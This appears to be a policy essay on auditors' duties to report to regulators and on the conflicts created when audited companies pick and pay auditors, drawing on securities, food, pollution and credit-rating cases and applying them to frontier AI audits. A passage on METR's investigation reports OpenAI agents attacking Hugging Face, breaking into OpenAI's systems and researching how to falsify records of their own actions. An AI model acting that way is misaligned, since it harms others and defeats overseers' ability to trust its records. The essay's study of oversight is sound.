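Auditors rarely used the duty in its early years. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) counted six reports up to mid-December 1999, and the later review counted another 23 up to mid-May 2003. The combined total of 29 is about four a year. The SEC handled roughly 600 enforcement cases in a single fiscal year, and about 23% of them, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing. Many of those cases would not have required a report, because the auditor did not know about the problem or the company fixed it, but the difference is still very large.

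The few reports that arrived were useful. By May 2003 the SEC had brought actions against 8 of the 29 companies and was still investigating 10. It closed the other 11 cases without formal action. Some of these companies had gone out of business, and others had taken steps that satisfied the SEC.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which represents the profession, told GAO that few reports should be expected because managers and boards usually deal with an illegal act once the auditor raises it, making a report unnecessary. SEC staff accepted this as one reason but thought there might be others, including auditors deciding that they did not have to report. The Institute disagreed.

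The number of reports alone can't show whether companies corrected illegal acts or auditors failed to report them. Suppose auditors find material illegal acts at 100 companies and file five reports with the SEC. The other 95 companies may all have put things right, or only 50 may have done so while the auditors of the remaining 45 kept quiet.

The SEC's investigations give some support to both sides. By the time of the first review, the SEC had identified seven more cases in which an auditor might have owed a report. It decided that four involved no apparent illegal act of the relevant kind, and it was pursuing the other three. Between October 2000 and May 2003, it brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report. Six ended in settlements, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC. Seven alleged failures is a lot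 compared with 29 reports, especially since investigators presumably missed some.

These figures end less than a year after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made auditors answer to a company's audit committee instead of its managers and increased the penalties for failing to report fraud. Auditors may well report more often now.

The SEC also had a much simpler source of information, a form that listed companies had to file within five business days of changing their auditor. The company had to disclose any disagreements with the old auditor over the previous two years, and whether that auditor had said it could no longer rely on management's statements or had asked for a much wider audit and been unable to carry it out. The SEC received about 2,800 of these forms in fiscal 2002, roughly half of them because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies.

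Most changes of auditor happen for innocent reasons, so officials had to search the forms for the few that mattered. But it is easy to establish whether an auditor has left, so nobody can dispute it for months. Under a rule like this, the European Commission would have learned more about why X replaced the firm that had criticised it. If the rule covered only a handful of frontier developers, officials would have very little extra to read.

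### Reporting to supervisors in Europe

Article 12 of the EU's 2014 Audit Regulation covers auditors of "public-interest entities", which include banks, insurers and listed companies. The auditor must promptly tell the company's supervisor about information that may lead to a material breach of the laws governing the company's business, a threat to its survival, or an audit opinion that is not clean. The auditor does not have to give management a chance to fix the problem first, as an American auditor does. An auditor that reports in good faith does not breach its duty of confidentiality.

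Article 7 of the same regulation, on suspected fraud, is closer to the American rule. The auditor must invite the company to investigate, and must inform the authorities if the company does not.

British bank auditors have had a duty to report since 1994. Before that, they could take concerns to the Bank of England but did not have to. The duty followed an official inquiry into the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which regulators shut down in 1991 because of massive fraud. Under regulations made in 2001, an auditor must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that a bank may have broken a rule in a way that could matter to the regulator, may no longer qualify for its authorisation, or may not survive. This duty is much easier to trigger than Section 10A because the auditor only has to believe that one of these things may be true.

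The duty to report still did not produce much communication between bank auditors and regulators before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Auditors* (2011), a House of Lords committee concluded that the two had met so rarely that both had neglected their duty. Parliament then required the new bank regulator to set up arrangements for exchanging information and opinions with auditors. Such arrangements seem a sensible addition to any reporting duty, because in a regular meeting an auditor can mention a worry that it could not yet defend in writing, and the regulator can ask about something the auditor has overlooked.

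### Wirecard and the fraud the auditor missed

A duty to report does not help if the auditor finds nothing. Wirecard, a German payments company once worth more than €20 billion, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade.

On June 18, EY declined to approve Wirecard's accounts for 2019. Article 12 requires auditors to report such a refusal to the regulator, but this one was already in the news. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

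The Financial Times reported that EY went more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held Wirecard's money, relying instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. An auditor that believes the money is there has no breach to report. Wirecard needed a better audit, which would ordinarily have included asking the bank directly for confirmation.

The Financial Times reported that an EY employee warned the firm in 2016 about possible fraud by Wirecard managers and an attempt to bribe an auditor. Specialists at EY looked into it, and the firm went on approving the accounts. An auditor that only has to report its own conclusions can keep a serious allegation to itself for years while deciding whether to believe it. A duty to pass on credible allegations of fraud by senior managers, even unproven ones, would have covered this case.

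German officials might not have acted on the warning. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but treated the parent as a technology company. In 2019 it temporarily banned investors from taking new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had written about suspected fraud. An auditor's report could have carried more weight than a newspaper's, but BaFin tended to believe Wirecard and did not consider itself responsible for most of the company.

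### Jensen Farms and the danger on the first page

EY did not have the crucial fact about Wirecard, while the auditor of Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, wrote down the one about the farm but did not see its importance.

On July 25, 2011, an auditor visited a melon farm's packing house and gave it a score of 96%, rated "superior". Melons from the farm then caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, in which 147 people fell ill and 33 died. The staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce investigated and published their findings in January 2012. The farm had recently changed its equipment and was washing melons in water without disinfectant. The auditor had noted the lack of disinfectant on the first page of the audit report.

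No law required the auditor to report the findings to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food. A duty to report emergencies would probably have changed nothing, because the auditor had awarded a score of 96% and so did not think there was an emergency. A duty to send the FDA every audit report would have been more likely to help, since a specialist there might have noticed the missing disinfectant.

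Even that would have depended on the deadline. Auditors in the FDA programme described below have 45 days to file a report. A report filed on the last permitted day, September 8, would have arrived more than five weeks after the first known patient became ill on July 31 and only six days before the farm recalled its melons on September 14.

### Two kinds of food audit

Congress created a programme with reporting duties in January 2011, six months before the Jensen Farms audit, but the FDA did not finish the detailed rules until 2015. The programme covers only foreign farms and factories that supply food to the United States, so it would not have applied to Jensen Farms anyway. The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which accredit the auditors (called "certification bodies" in the rules).

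eCFR's *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies To Conduct Food Safety Audits*, the online text of the regulations, defines two kinds of audit, and a facility must choose between them. A consultative audit is for internal use and prepares the facility for a regulatory audit. It covers industry standards as well as American food safety law. A regulatory audit covers only the law. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification* explains that only a regulatory audit can lead to a certificate.

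Suppose an auditor finds a refrigerator at a fish-processing plant running slightly too warm, which might make a few customers briefly ill. In a regulatory audit, the auditor must report the problem and the plant's plan for fixing it to the FDA within 45 days, even if the plant gets no certificate. In a consultative audit, the auditor gives the report to the plant and keeps a copy, which the FDA can see only by using its legal power to inspect food records.

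Suppose the auditor finds listeria all over a slicing machine. In either kind of audit, the auditor must immediately tell the FDA about anything that could cause or contribute to a serious danger to public health. It does not have to establish that anyone has broken the law or wait to see whether the plant cleans the machine. The auditor notifies the FDA first and then the plant, the reverse of the order in Section 10A.

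This seems a good compromise. Private consultative audits give plants a reason to look for their own faults, while the regulator still learns of the most dangerous ones. The rules also normally require an auditor to wait 13 months after a consultative audit before conducting a regulatory audit at the same plant. Auditors may check that a plant has fixed a problem but may not advise it on how to fix it, so they never have to judge their own advice.

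However, the duties apply only to audits within the programme, so a plant that wants an expert opinion without involving the FDA can hire an auditor outside it.

### Who joined the programme

The FDA can require a certificate before it admits a food it considers risky. Importers can also join a separate scheme that gives their food faster entry, but only if their suppliers are certified. Quality Assurance Magazine's *International Affairs* describes the attraction as letting a company's food "jump the line".

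The fast-entry scheme has attracted few importers. In its *Food Safety Modernization Act Voluntary Qualified Importer Program User Fee Rate* (2025), FDA expected at most seven returning applicants and two new ones for fiscal 2026. Each importer may buy from several suppliers, but about 200,000 foreign farms and factories offer food to the American market. FDA gives that figure in a 2025 paperwork filing, *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits*, where it also assumes that compulsory certification will affect 75 exporters in any given year.

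The filing's figures of 208 certification bodies and 25 accreditation bodies are assumptions used to estimate paperwork, not counts of members. Some large auditors did join. In March 2019 the FDA announced that the American National Standards Institute had accredited SGS North America and NSF Certification (FDA, 2019). The law also lets the FDA accredit auditors directly in some circumstances, but it had never done so by July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The programme is still running, and the FDA has set its fees for fiscal 2027.

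Fees probably don't explain much of the low demand. An accredited auditor pays the FDA $3,122 a year and an importer in the fast-entry scheme pays $9,620. The larger burden is that the importer must find a certified supplier for every food it wants to bring in faster, and those suppliers must accept unannounced audits and reports to the FDA. The low demand could mean that companies are avoiding the reports, or simply that they think faster entry is not worth the trouble.

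### Whether reporting makes audits worse

A reporting duty could lead a company to avoid an audit, its staff to say less during one, or the auditor to deliberately look less closely. The evidence differs for each of these effects.

The evidence from the food programme is consistent with companies avoiding audits but does not prove that they did. Listed American companies must be audited for as long as they remain listed, so the danger for them is that managers tell the auditor less. GAO counted reports but did not try to measure how frank managers were, so the small number of reports does not show whether this happens. Reports could even be rare because the duty works mainly as a threat, and managers fix problems that their auditor might otherwise report to the SEC.

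The evidence about auditors' incentives is better. CFO's *Don't Make Me Look Bad* describes a study of what happened to American audit offices after they reported a material weakness in a client's internal controls, meaning a flaw serious enough to let a large error into the accounts. The study used about 5,000 observations from 2004 to 2016, each covering one office in one year. Offices that reported a weakness tended to lose clients and fees.

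In San Francisco, an office of a large accounting firm reported no weaknesses in 12 audits and did 14 audits the next year. A rival's office reported one weakness in 26 audits and did 21 the next year. Two offices prove little, since either could have gained or lost clients for other reasons, but the researchers found the same pattern across the larger sample. The losses were larger when an office reported several weaknesses or criticised a large company.

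These auditors gave opinions on their clients' controls, and other companies could learn which offices were strict. An auditor might lose less business by reporting confidentially to the SEC, because only the client and the regulator need to know about the report, though that client could still switch auditors.

Section 10A and the EU and UK rules protect auditors from various legal claims when they report, but do not guarantee that the client will hire them again the next year. The food programme handles confidentiality by requiring auditors to secure the authority to notify the FDA, by contract or otherwise, before they begin. A client that has signed such a contract can hardly complain of a breach of confidentiality, but it can still choose a different auditor next time.

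These protections are still worth having, since an auditor that could be sued for an honest mistake would be foolish to report a mere suspicion. They work best when the auditor has little choice about whether to report. An auditor that must send in every report can truthfully tell an angry client that it had no alternative. A Section 10A report is much harder to present as a formality, because the auditor must first conclude that the client's managers failed to deal with an illegal act.

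### What should trigger a report

The older duties differ most in how much the auditor has to conclude before it must report.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | A material illegal act that management has not put right and that is likely to affect the auditor's report or make it resign | The SEC hears within two business days of the auditor's report to the board | Fix the problem first |
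| EU Article 12 | Information that may bring about a material breach, a threat to the company's survival or anything other than a clean opinion | "Promptly" | No obvious way, because the audit is compulsory |
| UK bank rules | A reasonable belief that the bank may have a problem that matters to the regulator | No fixed number of days | No obvious way, because the audit is compulsory |
| US food programme, serious risk | A condition that could cause or contribute to a serious health risk | Immediately | Hire an auditor outside the programme |
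| US food programme, full report | The end of a regulatory audit | 45 days | Choose a consultative audit |

Suppose the auditor of the example developer finds a message suggesting staff reran the biological-weapons test until the model scored below the threshold. Under a rule like Section 10A, the auditor would take this to management and judge whether the response was good enough. If the developer promised to run the test properly next time, the government might never hear about it. Under a rule like the British one, the auditor would have to report once it reasonably believed the developer might have broken an important rule. The FDA's wording would require an immediate warning if the auditor thought the released model could contribute to a serious risk.

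Easier triggers will produce more false alarms. That is a serious objection in a market with thousands of listed companies, where officials cannot investigate every suspicion, but a much weaker one for frontier AI. If the auditors of five developers each sent ten doubtful warnings a year, officials would have about one a week to investigate. The trigger for AI auditors should therefore be closer to the British or food safety version than to Section 10A.

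Words like "promptly" and "immediately" leave an auditor as much room to delay as the FRONTIER Act's deadlines would. The SEC's one-day deadlines come too late in the process to prevent such delay.

Even a low threshold for reporting would have missed Jensen Farms, where the auditor saw nothing alarming, and probably Wirecard before 2016. This is a reason to send full reports to the regulator automatically, and soon enough for someone to act on them. The food programme's 45-day deadline would be too slow for an AI model that millions of people may start using the day it is released.

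Developers will also want private practice audits, and banning them would discourage companies from looking for their own faults. The food programme has a workable approach. It lets the ordinary findings of a practice audit stay private but requires the auditor to report any serious danger, whatever the client hired it to do. AI laws could make the same duty a condition of the auditor's licence. A developer could still hire an unlicensed consultant for a practice audit, so the law would also need to require developers to report any serious danger the consultant found.

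## What happens when the auditee chooses and pays its auditor

Legal protection can stop a client from suing an auditor that reports it, but the client can still hire someone else next year. In almost every audit market, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no exceptions. This client-pays model gives an auditor a financial reason to withhold bad news. The strength of that reason depends on a few quantities that a law can change.

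### The price of bad news

Suppose an auditor has found something that its client wants to hide. If the auditor stays silent, someone may find out, with probability d, and the auditor will then suffer a penalty S, such as a fine or the loss of its licence. If it reports the finding, it raises the chance of losing the client by a, and that client's future fees are worth V. An auditor that cares only about money will report when

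d × S > a × V

Suppose the example developer's auditor learns that staff skipped a biological-weapons test. The auditor expects $10 million in future fees from the developer, and reporting the skipped test would raise the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points, so reporting costs it $5 million on average. If the penalty for concealing the skipped test is $20 million, the auditor will report it only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. A regulator that never repeats an auditor's work is unlikely to discover a quarter of what auditors conceal.

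Auditors who report problems may lose more income than the model suggests, because other clients notice which auditors are strict. This seems to have happened to American audit offices that reported weak controls.

California's SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result of the audit. Suppose the developer could offer a $1 million bonus for a clean report. Reporting the skipped test would then cost the auditor $6 million, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 30% for reporting to be worthwhile. Without the bonus, the threshold is 25%. The ban doesn't change a or V, because the developer can still pay a flat fee this year and choose a more agreeable auditor next year. The prospect of another contract works much like a bonus, and it is hard to forbid by law while the client chooses the auditor.

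If a public body assigned the auditor for a fixed term, the developer could not dismiss the auditor. The value of a might fall to 0.05 rather than to zero, because the developer could still complain to the public body or withhold other consulting work. The auditor would then report if the chance of discovery were above 2.5%.

However, the formula only applies once the auditor has found the problem, and finding it takes work. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one and the fee is the same for both. An assigned auditor can do the superficial audit, keep the $1 million, and have nothing to conceal because it found no problem.

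The remedy is a backcheck, in which a second party repeats some of the work to test the first auditor. If a regulator repeats a fifth of all audits, and a repeat exposes superficial work half the time, a superficial auditor has a 10% chance of being caught. With a $20 million penalty, superficial work costs the auditor $2 million on average, so the auditor does better financially by being thorough. But penalties for carelessness are usually lower than penalties for lying. With a $5 million penalty, the average cost is only $500,000, and the auditor does better financially by being superficial.

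### An experiment with polluting factories

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, to test a combination of these remedies. Since 1996, a court order had required factories there with high pollution potential to have yearly outside audits.

The old system already had much of what a licensing law would provide. The regulator certified auditors and recertified them every two years. Each four-person team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

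But the plants chose their auditors and reported paying them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

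1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

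Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare both systems with independent measurements.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
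| Backcheck readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

In the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Auditors seem to have favoured numbers slightly under the limit because a narrow pass looks plausible and attracts little attention.

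The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported far more narrow passes than the backchecks found.

Fifteen audit firms worked in both systems in the second year, and the same firm tended to report more pollution where the new rules applied. These firms held the same certificate throughout, but their honesty varied with the terms of the job. This matters for licensing because an entrance test tries to separate good auditors from bad ones.

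### Cleaner factories, with some qualifications

The researchers measured pollution at the plants again about six months after the last audit visits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, reports the reduction as 28%.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report gave other plants little reason to pollute less. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

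The average also depends on a few plants in the old system that had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated effect by almost half, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to believe those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, but two results offer clues. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck in the old system also became more accurate under that system, perhaps because they realised it could happen again. Neither the start of pay for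 accuracy nor these backchecks were randomised, so other changes could have played a part.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An assigned auditor who is paid too little will still skip the measurements. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. An auditor who faces backchecks but depends on plants for work still gains from a reputation for leniency. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the package, but it doesn't show whether assignment would work on its own.

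Gujarat, however, adopted the assignment and fixed fees. The state's software began assigning auditors at random in early 2015, and plants now pay a fixed fee. The regulator's leaders also approved backchecks by academic experts in 2012, but seven years later officials were still only scrutinising the auditors' reports, according to 3ie's review *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie had supported the experiment. A former official said the regulator had taken up the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

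In the model's terms, Gujarat lowered a and did much less about d. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not change their rules. Neither state had an existing system of outside audits to reform.

India has since extended random assignment on paper. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that assign registered environmental auditors to projects at random. The rules bar auditors from having family, business or financial ties to the companies they audit and from checking their own work. They leave audit fees to later guidelines. One provision still mentions audits that the company itself assigns, so it is unclear whether random assignment covers every audit.

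Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, objects that a government official's report overrides the auditor's if the two conflict. The students think this makes the private audit close to worthless. But the override could equally serve as a backcheck, if officials inspect often enough to contradict a dishonest auditor. The students' stronger objection is that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, so outsiders cannot check them.

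### More competitors, more lenient inspections

The Gujarat experiment took away the client's choice of auditor. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied what happens when clients have more choice, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

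In the model, each additional garage nearby raises the value of a. State rules restricted the price of a test, so garages had few other ways to attract customers. The findings are correlations, and areas with many garages may differ in other ways, but the loss of customers after a failed test fits the explanation well.

The garages needed the state's permission to inspect cars. This counts against Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, which relies on licences to stop competition from lowering standards. The state can at least look for garages with suspiciously high pass rates, because it has data on thousands of tests per garage. The FRONTIER Act might produce only ten or so licensed assessments a year, too few for any statistical test to identify a lenient auditor.

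### Credit ratings and the plan to assign them

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors and some regulations rely on these grades. Investors mostly paid for ratings until the early 1970s, but since then the companies that issue the debt have usually paid. An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the agency that gives the most favorable one.

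Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest this affects the ratings. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the team on the business side, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was larger when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

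In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which the credit rating agencies would charge for their ratings up front. Like SB 813's ban, this made the fee depend less on the result, but the issuer still chose which agency to hire for its next deal.

In May 2010, the US Senate voted for a reform much closer to Gujarat's. Senator Al Franken's amendment would have created a board, under the SEC, to choose which agency gave each new structured security its first rating. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might take an assigned rating as the government's view. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 but has never set up an assignment system.

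The first objection is partly right, because an agency that receives work by rotation regardless of its record has the same reason to be lazy as the assigned auditor on a flat fee. But that is a reason to use backchecks and give accurate agencies more work, not to let issuers choose, since issuers reward agencies for generous ratings.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

An auditor can depend on a company without charging it a fee. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment. METR did use about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run its analysis with AI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026)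 adds that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

The credits are a fairly small conflict of interest, since METR spent them on the investigation. OpenAI's control over the terms mattered more. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers fell outside the scope, as did the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says in the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

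METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a damaging report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says these concerns affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. In this case, V in the model is future access instead of future fees. The penalty for softening a finding was close to zero because no law governed the investigation.

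Brundage and colleagues describe this as a general problem. Companies take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, so an evaluator that embarrasses a company may lose access to that company's next model.

Still, the report included damaging findings, among them that about 700 agents had joined an attack on another company and that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI also became more helpful as the work went on. It had planned to host the investigators for two days but invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they complained of gaps. But OpenAI had already described the incident in public, which made candour less risky for both sides.

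METR is funded by donations and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have supplied access and credits. Its fundraising page says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. An undated post by METR's founder, Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* says METR was open to such donations within limits, which suggests that it has since tightened its policy. Barnes also writes that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

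METR does not present itself as a solution to this problem. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never meant to claim to have audited anything. An organization funded by donors does not need client fees, but donors can have preferences too, and those who fund research on the dangers of AI may hope to see dangers reported.

METR disclosed the credits in the report itself, but readers of FrontierMath results were not told that OpenAI had funded the test. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test AI models. OpenAI's funding became public when the company announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, against less than 2% for earlier models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and a contractor complained that the mathematicians who wrote problems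 had not known about it. The score may have been fair, but readers who did not know about the funding could not take it into account.

### Rules on independence

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with AI companies, and that people who move between the industry and auditing wait for a cooling-off period. They also propose standard terms of engagement, which would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

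The disclosure rule would have addressed the problem with FrontierMath. Standard terms would have helped METR. They could let the investigator set the dates and scope, for example, and have an official settle disputes over redactions. A cooling-off period would reduce auditors' temptation to go easy on a future employer.

None of these rules determines who gets next year's contract, and most conflict-of-interest rules have the same gap. They may force an auditor to remove a team member who owns $50,000 of the developer's shares, but still allow the firm to expect $10 million in fees from that developer, because such fees are a normal part of the business.

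*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects to IVOs mainly because the verifiers' financial interests may clash with high safety standards if developers select and pay them. Supporters of IVOs argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than any agency and that competition keeps their standards high. The New York garages are evidence for the essay's objection.

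The essay applies the criticism to the FRONTIER Act and to a pilot scheme in Connecticut, where the state may approve up to five IVOs whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court. That benefit makes the problem worse, because a developer will pay more for a certificate with legal value and have more reason to look for a lenient IVO. The essay proposes replacing the whole arrangement with compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments.

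### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay an auditor without letting the client control the money: payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and fees from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They find little evidence on which would work best and do not recommend one.

A small levy could be enough. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise $3.3 million a year from a developer at the threshold, and nearly $17 million from five. That would pay for an audit of each company at the second of the four assurance levels, which costs $1 million or more, and might cover one at the third.

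Whoever runs the pool then decides which auditors get work. If that official wants to avoid conflict or promote the national AI industry, auditors will learn to please the official instead of the developer. Random assignment is attractive partly because it gives nobody this power. According to J-PAL, neither auditors nor regulators in Gujarat have any say in which auditor the software assigns to a particular plant. Random assignment helps little, though, if only two or three auditors can do the job.

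A less drastic option is to let the developer choose from a list of licensed auditors, but for a single term of, say, four years that neither side can end early or renew. The auditor would have no further contract to lose, so it would risk much less by reporting bad news. A platform like X could not have replaced its auditor after one critical annual audit. But the developer would still make the first choice and could pick the firm with the mildest reputation. Assignment addresses both this problem and the threat of retaliation.

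A time limit achieves little by itself, as Gujarat's rule shows. An auditor could audit the same plant for at most three years, but the plant could change auditors sooner, and nobody repeated the auditor's readings.

Backchecks are harder to arrange for AI than for chimneys, but they could work for parts of an audit. A second team could rerun a random sample of the biological-weapons tests, or confirm from the release log that the company tested the model it released. The FRONTIER Act would already let officials order such repeats. With ten reports a year, Gujarat's rate of 20% would mean repeating two, at $1 million or more each, which a federal programme could afford. If officials chose the reports at random and in secret, every IVO would have to prepare all its work as though someone might repeat it.

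Two careful teams could, however, disagree about whether a threshold is "adequate", so a mismatch would not prove that either had been dishonest or lazy. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky here, because they would earn more by guessing what the second team was likely to say. The strongest evidence for reforming how auditors are paid therefore applies to the factual part of an AI audit, and much less to the part for which the FRONTIER Act requires a licence.

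### Reputation

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that an auditor sells little besides its credibility, so if it is caught hiding a finding, its other clients' reports lose value too. This can be a powerful deterrent. Suppose a scandal would cost the auditor in the first example $200 million of other business, on top of the $20 million penalty. It would then report the skipped test even if the chance of discovery were only 2.3%.

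Reputation therefore favours large firms, which have many clients to lose. There is some evidence that reputation matters even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found signs in related work that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also suggest that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but add that in the United States this has not been enough without oversight. The large accounting firms that criticised Europe's platforms may also have been protecting their reputations.

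But an auditor's reputation suffers only when someone discovers its failure. EY had one of the best-known names in auditing and approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. A reputation for strictness also appeals only to some developers. A developer that wants to convince sceptical hospitals or banks has a reason to hire a strict auditor, but one that only needs to satisfy the law does not. Backchecks would make reputation more useful, because strict auditors could use the results as evidence of their strictness.

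### Cooperation

The other reply is that auditors need their clients' help. METR's investigators could not have found the relevant records among tens of thousands of agents without OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI gave them more data than it first planned. A company may give less help to an auditor it did not choose and does not trust. For example, it could answer the auditor's questions truthfully without offering any other information.

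There is good reason to be cautious about copying Gujarat's scheme exactly. An auditor there needed about a day at a plant per visit, and a pollution reading does not depend much on the manager's goodwill. An AI auditor may need months to learn how a company trains and releases its models. Duflo and colleagues recognise the same difficulty in financial audit, where learning a client's books is expensive, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

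The argument is weaker where the law compels access. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticises OpenAI for its restrictive terms and suggests that serious incidents should trigger compulsory investigations. The reader's model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes without needing an airline's invitation. METR had to weigh each criticism against the risk that no company would invite it again, which would be much less of a concern for an auditor with a legal right to return.

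A developer could also have the right to reject one assigned auditor for a stated reason, such as recent work for a direct competitor, but would then have to accept the next. This would address the most reasonable objections to assignment without letting the developer search for an auditor it likes.

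## Whether there are enough competent auditors

A regulator needs several competent auditors to choose from before it can assign them at random or have a second team repeat their work. Many firms sold some form of AI assurance in 2026, but very few could have judged whether the example developer's biological-weapons threshold was too high.

### Who sells AI audits

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research come closest to being competent auditors. They test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, so their staff know how these models work. But in early 2026 they had only just begun auditing, even at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

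Bias-audit firms have more practice, but on much narrower questions. An auditor who can calculate an impact ratio correctly may know nothing about biological weapons. There are also few of these firms. The New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected came from only 11 auditors, and Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, reported that only a handful of companies independently audited automated-decision tools for the tools' makers.

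Accounting firms have far more staff and long experience checking whether companies follow rules. Inspection companies such as Bureau Veritas and Intertek, which already check food safety and environmental standards, are also moving into AI, according to *Auditors have a role in Canadian AI governance initiatives*, an undated article on the OECD's AI policy website. The article describes a Canadian pilot in which EY would audit the AI practices of ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta. The pilot seemed designed to test the standard EY would use, rather than whether EY was qualified to use it.

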